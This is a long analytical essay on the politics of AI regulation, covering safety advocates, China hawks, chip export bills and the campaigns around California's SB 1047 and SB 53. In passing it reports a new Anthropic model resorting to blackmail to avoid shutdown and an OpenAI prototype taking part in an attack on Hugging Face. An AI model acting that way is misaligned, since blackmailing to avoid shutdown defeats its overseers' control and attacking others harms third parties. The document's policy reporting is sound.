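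Warnings about extinction may also be poor at holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public pressure for regulation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the scenario. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern. If that is right, safety advocates who want public support have a practical reason to talk about the issues the critics raise.

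### Replies and joint work

Safety advocates welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry about others too. The post notes that Hoes mocked existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias she had would have favoured the critics.

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a sound reason to investigate the risk of extinction even if extinction is unlikely, but it does not establish how much a government should spend or which freedoms it should restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about estimating the probability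 also apply here.

Some researchers reject the choice between addressing current harms and addressing existential risk. Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden takeover by AI from an "accumulative" existential risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock. She argues that manipulation and the concentration of power could themselves lead to catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments assign different harms to different departments, and that the two camps test their disagreements empirically. They cite open letters that drew on both camps, including calls to protect independent researchers who test AI systems and to restrict deepfakes made without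 consent.

Some of these interests came together to support SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and its supporters included civil-society groups, unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic. AI ethics groups also worked with safety groups in 2025 to oppose a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

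The AI Now Institute now criticises companies for breaking the kind of promise that safety advocates asked them to make. In early 2026 Anthropic loosened its responsible scaling policy, a pledge that tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. According to the institute, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, responded that Anthropic's attempts to prevent human harm had always fallen short.

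## China hawks

China hawks treat technological rivalry with China as a primary security problem. Many opponents of frontier safety rules borrowed the hawks' warning that regulation would give China the lead. Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI, and IBM, Meta and their allies told Congress that strict rules would cause America to lose its advantage. But someone who fears China can try to speed up American companies, hold back Chinese ones, or both. In 2025 and 2026, hawks in Congress fought with Nvidia over whether the company should sell AI chips to China at all.

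### The race argument

The argument against safety rules runs as follows:

1. The country with the most capable AI will have the strongest economy and armed forces.
2. Safety rules slow American companies down.
3. China will not slow its own companies down.
4. Safety rules therefore help China overtake the United States.

At the March 2026 Hill and Valley Forum, a conference of technology investors and lawmakers, Keith Rabois of the venture firm Khosla Ventures said that America was in an "existential AI race" and that the winner would dominate the world economy (Munis, 2026, *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*). By "existential" he meant a threat to a country's power, not to human survival.

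Having the best model may matter less than using AI widely. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, told the forum that China's one small advantage was its practical approach to using AI, while American laboratories were obsessed with AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's history of electricity in factories supports his view. If economic power depends on adoption, a law that covers only the few largest models has little effect on the race. A short lead could matter more in cyberwarfare, where an attacker may need only one flaw that defenders have not yet found.

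How much a safety rule reduces America's lead over China also depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose American companies lead by six months. If a law adds a month of testing before each release, and engineers work on the next model in the meantime, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If a law slows research by 10 percent, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year and is gone in five years. SB 1047 mostly required tests, security and paperwork, so its effect would have been closer to the one-month delay. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have erased a six-month lead if China had ignored it.

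The argument also assumes that Chinese companies advance independently of American ones. Sankar claimed that China had AI only because of "distillation attacks" on American models. He exaggerated, since Chinese laboratories also do original research. But to the extent that they copy American models, delaying an American release delays the Chinese copy.

### China's rules and the size of the American lead

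China regulates AI companies more heavily than the race argument implies. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm with the internet regulator to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. In practice, a Chinese company needs official approval to launch a chatbot, a requirement that SB 1047 did not include.

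However, these rules mainly address political control, fraud and misinformation. They exempt research and systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they have no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to write a safety plan before training. A Chinese standards committee published a framework in 2024 that covers weapons and loss of human control, but it is voluntary. Hawks are therefore right that China has not matched the rules they oppose, although Chinese companies still cannot release whatever they like.

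In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American models on the market. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to alarm American companies. The true gap is probably larger, because American labs also have unreleased models, such as the OpenAI prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The hawks' worry has some merit, because the United States could lose a lead of only a few months. But Chinese companies got this close while the United States had almost no binding frontier safety rules, so regulation cannot be the main reason the lead is small.

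### The Hill and Valley Forum and the American Edge Project

Jacob Helberg, a former policy adviser at Google, started the forum in 2022 as a dinner for about 100 investors and lawmakers. According to the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, the dinners introduced legislators to companies that wanted to sell defence technology to the government. Founders Fund, the billionaire Peter Thiel's venture firm, sponsored the forum's dinner and had invested in many of these companies, including the weapons maker Anduril. The forum helped draft and promote the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

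By May 2024 Helberg and his associates were preparing an executive order to dismantle Biden's AI rules if Trump won, according to people familiar with the plan. They also intended to push for AI grants and contracts that could benefit many of the group's members. Trump canceled Biden's order in January 2025, but he had already promised in December 2023 to do so, so Helberg's draft may have made little difference.

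Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said the group really wanted the government to "pump a bunch of money into their products and stay out of their way". Helberg replied that weapons makers had profited in the Second World War but the whole country had benefited more. This is a fair defence of government contracts but a poor argument against regulation, because the wartime government also told companies what to make. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, reminded the 2026 forum that President Roosevelt had enlisted Ford to build bombers, but in 1942 the same government also stopped Ford from making cars for civilians.

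The forum grew more influential under Trump. In July 2025 it co-hosted "Winning the AI Race", the event at which the administration unveiled its AI Action Plan. Fortune describes the event as a live podcast, with David Sacks and his *All-In* co-hosts on stage. Helberg was by then Trump's nominee for a senior post at the State Department. Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025) reports that he and his co-founders shared the aim of blunting China.

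The forum was not simply a campaign against safety rules. The Washington Times (2024) reported that its 2024 programme included Anthropic researchers in a session on the global balance of AI power. Stephens rejected both overregulation and a "blank check" for Silicon Valley. But talk of a race tends to crowd out other subjects. Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, described two Washington events where officials, generals and AI companies talked constantly about beating China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that winning the AI race was not "open for discussion". Goldman heard nobody mention that a new Anthropic model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

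Companies also paid for groups that spread the argument. *The Washington Post* revealed in 2022 that Facebook, now Meta, had supplied the $4 million that launched the American Edge Project in 2019. The group warned that antitrust bills targeting Facebook and other companies would weaken American technology companies against Chinese ones, and it later used the same reasoning against strict AI regulation. The argument served Facebook's interests in both cases. Like Americans for Prosperity's objection to licences, it was in use before anyone proposed a frontier safety rule.

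### Speed or denial

China hawks who mainly want speed have reason to oppose safety rules, while those who mainly want to keep the technology from China have reason to support export controls, which are government limits on selling goods such as advanced chips abroad. The latter may also want laboratories to guard their models better, because stealing a model's weights would immediately erase a six-month lead, which no testing requirement could do.

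Denying China AI technology can also mean limiting open-weight models, since anyone there can download them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for military use. Two months later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, and critics feared it would outlaw sharing or downloading open models. Hawley did not oppose safety rules, and in September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, whereas SB 1047 had let developers run their own tests.

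A hawk of this kind could have welcomed SB 1047's requirements to protect models from theft and to check the customers of large computing clusters. In 2026 hawks were demanding action against Chinese companies that rented American chips in foreign data centres, and such checks might reveal customers of that kind. But SIIA and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the checks in 2024.

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to deny China access to advanced AI. It limited chip sales to most of the world and controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of open ones. The Trump administration scrapped it within months. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Nvidia said the rule rested on "doomer science fiction". Opponents of safety legislation had used the same insult,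 and Nvidia was now using it against export controls, which many of the strongest China hawks in Congress supported.

### The H20 and the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker version of its best chips, to stay within the limits on exports to China. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump at Mar-a-Lago.

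Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, responded with the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before getting a licence to sell them to China or other "countries of concern", and barred them from giving foreign buyers better prices. They could still have exported chips that no American customer wanted. The Senate included the measure in the annual defence bill it passed in October 2025.

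The case for the act depended on whether chips were scarce. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told *Transformer* that demand had exceeded supply since 2022, so every chip sold to China would have been one fewer for other customers. Nvidia replied that H20 sales did not affect its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, thought this made little sense because the H20 and Nvidia's better chips used the same components and factories. He was right if those factories were at full capacity. But the policy analyst Paul Triolo suggested that waits of months might be normal for such orders, in which case the act would have solved a smaller problem than its supporters claimed.

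CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* also opposes the act, comparing it to the Diffusion Rule and objecting that the act would even have restricted older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

Some of the act's supporters stood to gain from it. investingLive (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed it, and that they liked a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence. Amazon and Microsoft buy many of Nvidia's chips, so first refusal would have helped them regardless of the act's effect on China. This fits Yandle's model of bootleggers and Baptists, since Banks argued from national security while the cloud companies would have got their chips sooner. Some observers suspected that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also used chips from Amazon and Google.

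Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, also campaigned for the act. A statement in its press release, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, compares advanced chips to a "jet engine" that will keep the American AI industry in the lead. Safety advocates had a reason to use this language of a race with China, because it won them Republican allies whom warnings about extinction might not have persuaded.

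The White House took Nvidia's side. Sacks argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in November that White House officials were pressing lawmakers to drop the measure. Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December, and Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the omission a major win for Nvidia. The company had spent $3.5 million on lobbying by November, according to investingLive.

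### The H200 and the bills of 2026

The same month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip than its Blackwell models but much more powerful than the H20. In return, the government would collect a 25 percent tariff. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Huang had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that such sales were good for national security because they would discourage China from developing its own chips.

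China did not behave as this argument predicted. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that China refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, explained that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Offering older American chips is unlikely to persuade a government that is determined not to depend on them.

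China's refusal also means that the H200 decision helped Chinese laboratories less than hawks had feared. Smuggled and rented chips may have helped them more. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, and some of this training may have happened in data centres abroad. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the hardware maker Supermicro over an alleged plot to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. Opponents of export controls can cite this as proof that the controls fail, while hawks can blame the government for not enforcing them. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, because companies that smuggle or rent chips probably pay more and get fewer.

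Hawks in Congress put forward three more bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, cover remote access through data centres abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export, for example by location.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

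The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026 over Sacks's objections. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Republican senators and Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat. Warren then announced a Senate version of the bill with Banks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that Amodei was also asking lawmakers for an AI transparency law. Anthropic was therefore pursuing export controls and safety rules together. Both could also help it commercially, the controls by holding back Chinese competitors.

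By July, the Senate's defence package included versions of all three bills. Senators had shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bills, arguing that they could make American companies less competitive.

In November a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. Huang confirmed a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American intelligence suspected her of working for China, but Huang says he does not believe it. Lawmakers told Reuters that the news made the bills more likely to pass, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

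The scandal also exposed a split in the administration. Caputo and Curi's sources say that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November, and that Lutnick stalled it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the controls. Lutnick, who had told a Washington gala that America had to win the AI race, warned that the controls would start a trade war. The sources are anonymous officials, some probably Lutnick's rivals, and the Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted him.

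On 16 November the administration barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The next day, Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling the H200 to China, after $2.4 billion of such sales in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent saw no need for further limits on older chips.

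The bills were close to passing in early December. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker who had to consent before the measures could enter the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

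The same day, Scott questioned Huang in public, saying that losing the AI race "is not an option" and that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Opponents of SB 1047 had used the same premise about the race to argue for leaving companies alone. Warren told the hearing that she also wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. Huang, whose company had denied for years that anyone was smuggling its chips, admitted that he now believed it was happening, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

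The table compares positions on chip exports with positions on safety rules.

| | Chips for China | Rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Lobbied against the GAIN AI Act | Huang said rules would "suffocate startups" |
| Trump White House | Allowed H20 and H200 sales; opposed the GAIN AI Act | Told agencies to challenge state AI laws |
| Microsoft | Supported the GAIN AI Act | Opposed SB 1047 |
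| Anthropic | Supported the GAIN AI Act and wider controls | Supported SB 53 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Disputed Nvidia's case against the GAIN AI Act | Sponsored SB 1047 |
| Elizabeth Warren | Supports all three bills of 2026 | Wants limits on AI development |

Investors were also divided over whether to invest in China. Rabois said his firm would not consider it. But in April 2025 the venture firm Benchmark reportedly led a $75 million investment in the Chinese startup behind the AI agent Manus. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Delian Asparouhov, a co-founder of the Hill and Valley Forum, criticised Benchmark for the investment.

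### Paid warnings about China

In 2026 *Wired* reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. The group is a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising organisation supported by leading figures in the technology industry. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the report, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged them to discuss the risks to American jobs, data privacy and national security.

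The payments are good evidence that the organisers considered fear of China useful, but weaker evidence that they did not believe the messages, since charities and political parties also pay to spread messages they believe. Secret payments would be more damaging, because followers may mistake an undisclosed advertisement for an influencer's own opinion. Of the topics chosen, only national security is specific to China. American AI can also threaten jobs and privacy, so those risks are a reason to regulate AI generally.

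A better test of sincerity is whether people hold to the argument when it goes against their own interests. Nvidia does badly on this test. In November 2025, Huang warned that China was on track to win the AI race and complained about state regulation, while his company lobbied to sell China more chips. He may have sincerely believed that these sales would keep China dependent, but they were also worth billions of dollars to Nvidia.

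Several hawks have gone against their political allies or their own financial interests. Banks fought a White House of his own party over the GAIN AI Act. Rabois's firm gives up potential earnings in China, although it also invests in OpenAI, which benefits from talk of a race. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong criticize the administration and argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson asked the executives at the 2026 forum to "accept some minor constraints" to keep American technology out of rivals' hands. He was talking about exports, but supporters of SB 1047 had asked companies for much the same thing.

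## The campaigns against California's SB 1047 and SB 53

By the summer of 2024, venture capitalists, large companies, think tanks, open-source developers and professors all opposed SB 1047, and in September Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later the legislature passed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, which faced a much smaller opposition. The letters, votes and registered positions from the two campaigns are the best evidence of which opponents worked together and which would have accepted a different law.

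### Registered opponents and open letters

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 early. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents in April 2024, when few legislators shared their concerns. The Senate voted 32 to 1 for the bill on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

By 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed 19 opponents and two groups that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. Seventeen of the 19 were business associations, and the other two were companies that handle insurance claims and medical care. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the committee on behalf of a coalition of associations, which probably explains why the list included groups with no obvious interest in frontier models, such as the Flasher Barricade Association.

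Many of the best-known opponents were missing from the committee's list of opponents, which contained no AI developer, venture capital firm, university or open-source organisation. But Meta, Google and Microsoft had sent legislators long letters, and The Markup quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune (2024). A company could lobby in private and leave formal opposition to its trade association. The committee's list of 39 supporters included startups such as Elicit and two venture firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, so startups and investors were not united against the bill.

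Academics and open-source developers mostly campaigned through open letters. The largest group to include both signed *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* in September. Its signatories said they favoured "thoughtful regulation" based on evidence, but argued that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development and investment. The website lists 228 signatures, although at least four people appear twice. The first three are from Berkeley professors, including Ion Stoica, who also co-founded the AI company Databricks. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, without mentioning his job at Meta.

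Three people from Andreessen Horowitz signed the same letter, as did five from the Abundance Institute, a Chamber of Progress director and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism. The signatures are good evidence that professors, investors and lobbyists acted together at the end of the campaign, but weaker evidence of their employers' positions, since anyone could sign through an online form. An OpenAI researcher and a Google engineer also signed, and neither could commit their company.

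### How the arguments reached Congress

The campaign's most useful allies were California Democrats in Washington. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She said that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Her main objection was that nobody had yet developed the standards and tests the bill relied on. She also thought developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for misuse. She cited research by Sayash Kapoor and others on open models, and a new federal report that advised against restricting them for now. Like Andreessen Horowitz five days earlier, she used Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe as a warning, but she cited a news article for it and may not have taken the example from the firm.

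Some of her criticisms were out of date. She objected that companies would have to follow voluntary guidance that did not exist yet, but the Assembly committee had deleted that duty in June. She also warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model with a "kill switch", but the committee had narrowed that requirement at the same time. In any case, companies that sell access to a model can already withdraw it at any time. Wiener disputed several of her claims four days later in a reply that Safe Secure AI (2024) published.

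Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, issued his own statement on 13 August. Two days later, before the legislature had passed the bill, he, Lofgren and six other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto it. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes the request as a rare move.

Nancy Pelosi then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, relied on Lofgren's letter, the letter from the eight House members, and Fei-Fei Li's opinion. Sunny Gandhi, vice president of the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, complained in *Setting the Record Straight* that Pelosi had repeated many of the House members' points and that a gridlocked Congress was obstructing a state. Politico reported another possible motive, that Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat.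 Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

The fullest account of the members' reasoning is a letter that Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) sent to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, on 19 August. They wrote that their staff regularly discussed AI risks with academics, civil society, companies of all sizes, open-source developers and venture capitalists. They cited Mozilla's statement on openness and a paper co-written by Deborah Raji. They also used Emily Bender's criticism of AI hype against the bill, saying that her testimony to the House had contradicted many of its assumptions. Bender distrusted the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated, and she was not commenting on the bill, since she testified in October 2023, almost four months before Wiener introduced it.

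Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the government should control the physical materials needed to make weapons, and that a developer could release an open model in another state for Californians to download. Controls on materials help against biological and chemical weapons but not against cyberattacks, which the bill also covered. The second argument assumes that the law would not apply to a developer that left California, which Wiener disputed.

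Trade groups soon cited the politicians. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce referred to Lofgren's letter and Khanna's statement when it asked Newsom for a veto. Six days later, NetChoice and seven co-signatories sent a joint letter. The footnotes in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* cite the eight House members and an analysis by Context Fund, the open-source advocacy group, which also signed the letter. Chamber of Progress announced the letter in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), pointing to growing opposition from Pelosi and the state's congressional delegation. The politicians' staff had been consulting industry, and industry groups could now present their position as that of prominent California Democrats.

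### What the August amendments changed

On 15 August, the day the House members wrote to Newsom, Wiener accepted the amendments on perjury, the Frontier Model Division and the standard of care. Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener made several changes, including abolishing the division. He adopted some of the company's proposals, and the following week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", TechYes reports.

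OpenAI did not move closer to supporting SB 1047. It wrote to Wiener on 21 August that AI policy should be "federally-driven" and not a patchwork of state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). No amendment to a state bill could meet that objection. Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but that passing one would be "an uphill fight".

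The table sets out what some of the main critics wanted and what they did after the amendments.

| Group | Main objection | Amendment sought | Granted? | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prescriptive technical requirements | Abolish the Frontier Model Division, among others | The division, yes; others in part | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Burden on startups and model developers | Reconsider the perjury clause | Yes | Opposed |
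| California Chamber of Commerce | Developers answer for other people's misuse | Place liability on the malicious user | In part | Asked for a veto |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Effect on open models | Define "reasonable assurance" more precisely | Replaced with "reasonable care" | Mozilla urged Newsom to "pursue alternatives" |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | Too little scientific evidence | Put the bill aside for further study | No | Opposed, but praised the amendments |
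| OpenAI | States should not set AI policy | Leave the subject to the federal government | No | Opposed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Vague definitions and government control | Keep only the public computing cluster | No | Last listed in June as "support if amended" |

Anthropic was the only company or group in the table that switched to supporting the bill. Andreessen Horowitz got the change it asked for on perjury and still opposed the bill, so its complaint about perjury cannot have been decisive. It is harder to tell whether Mozilla's complaints were decisive, because Wiener met only some of its requests.

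The amendments also prompted a new objection. In a comment on the September open letter, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the safest way to show reasonable care would be to copy what every other company did, so developers would avoid new and possibly better safety methods for fear of being sued. This is a fair concern, but courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it, so a developer could still depart from common practice with good reason.

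When the legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, nine senators voted against it, up from one in May, even though the final text was weaker in several respects. The campaign had probably lost Wiener some votes, but he still had a comfortable majority.

### Newsom's decision

The opponents then focused on Governor Newsom. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, wrote to him on 30 August that the bill would hurt innovation, California's economy and national security. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies called efforts to promote AI safety "critical", but repeated the mistaken claim that developers would be liable "regardless of culpability".

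Some opponents also had personal access to Newsom. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the investor Ron Conway apparently lobbied against the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021. The blog also names Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, as influential opponents. Its account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it is weak evidence that these men changed Newsom's mind. Newsom had already warned at a conference in May that California could "over regulate" AI.

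Public opinion would have been a reason to sign the bill. Astral Codex Ten reports that opponents published a poll with loaded questions, and that Californians supported the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a second poll, for which people from both sides had agreed on fairer wording.

Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might become "equally or even more dangerous". It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".
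- It took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
- It was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how their abilities are developing.

The first reason resembles the California Chamber's complaint about measuring danger by size, the second resembles the argument for regulating uses, and the third resembles Lofgren's demand for evidence. But Newsom rejected two of the opponents' broadest claims. He disagreed that there was "no problem here to solve", and he thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. Lofgren praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), but repeated that the federal government should handle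 the issue.

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention startups, open-source models, perjury or China, although opponents had raised them all summer. These concerns may still have influenced him, since a veto message is a public justification and not a record of how a governor decided.

Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really opposed the bill because it neglected small models. Trade groups had made a similar complaint, but without asking for wider coverage. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is stronger evidence against his first two reasons, because it also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how they are used. He may have thought a rough threshold was acceptable for disclosure rules but not for stricter duties, in which case he objected to the duties more than to the threshold.

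After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the House members to lead on the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, such as whistleblower protections, MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

### Coordination and self-interest

The opponents of SB 1047 were a discourse coalition in Hajer's sense, because they repeated one another's arguments but did not all want the same law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress, for instance, took up the phishing example from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay within months.

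There is also direct evidence of coordination, mainly among trade associations and free-market groups, which signed joint letters throughout the campaign. Y Combinator organised its startup founders, and the House members organised themselves. Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote separately, as did Mozilla and its two partners. According to Maginative, Li and Andrew Ng publicly opposed the bill after meeting Wiener, which suggests that they formed their own views of it. Nobody has produced a plan or budget that covered all these groups.

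Yandle's model of bootleggers and Baptists fits part of the campaign. Large developers stood to save money on audits and avoid new liability if the bill failed, and their investors stood to gain too. Professors and open-source advocates supplied reasons that sounded less selfish, and politicians preferred to cite them, as when Pelosi quoted Li rather than Google. But the same person could be both Baptist and bootlegger, since Li had founded an AI company and LeCun worked for one.

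Opponents of SB 1047 borrowed arguments from civil-liberties groups and AI ethics critics, but Yandle's model fits these groups and critics poorly. His Baptists got the law they wanted, whereas they gained little from a veto that brought neither the public computing cluster the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted nor the new rules for AI companies that Bender wanted.

Andreessen's version of the model, in which large AI companies are the bootleggers, fits less well because most of them opposed the bill. Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI came to support it.

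One signatory of the open letter claimed that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. Opponents had a better example in Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety and owned a stake in an AI company. But Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave up equity worth about $20 million after critics called it a conflict of interest. No prominent opponent is known to have given up as much.

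### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener designed SB 53 to carry out recommendations from the working group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The new bill dropped the earlier one's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and its checks on customers of computing clusters. It instead required developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, emphasises that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

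Wiener also weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended in July would have required independent audits from 2030 and applied to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue. By September, the bill no longer required audits, and its main duties applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Companies would send assessments of the models they use internally to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

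SB 53 passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 in May and the Assembly by 45 to 7 in September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025).

Official counts of SB 53's registered opponents differ. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection begins by listing two outright opponents, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and three groups that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The full list at the end of the analysis has five outright opponents and four conditional ones. The final Senate analysis lists eight opponents without separating the two kinds. It omits Chamber of Progress from the list but includes that group's argument against the bill.

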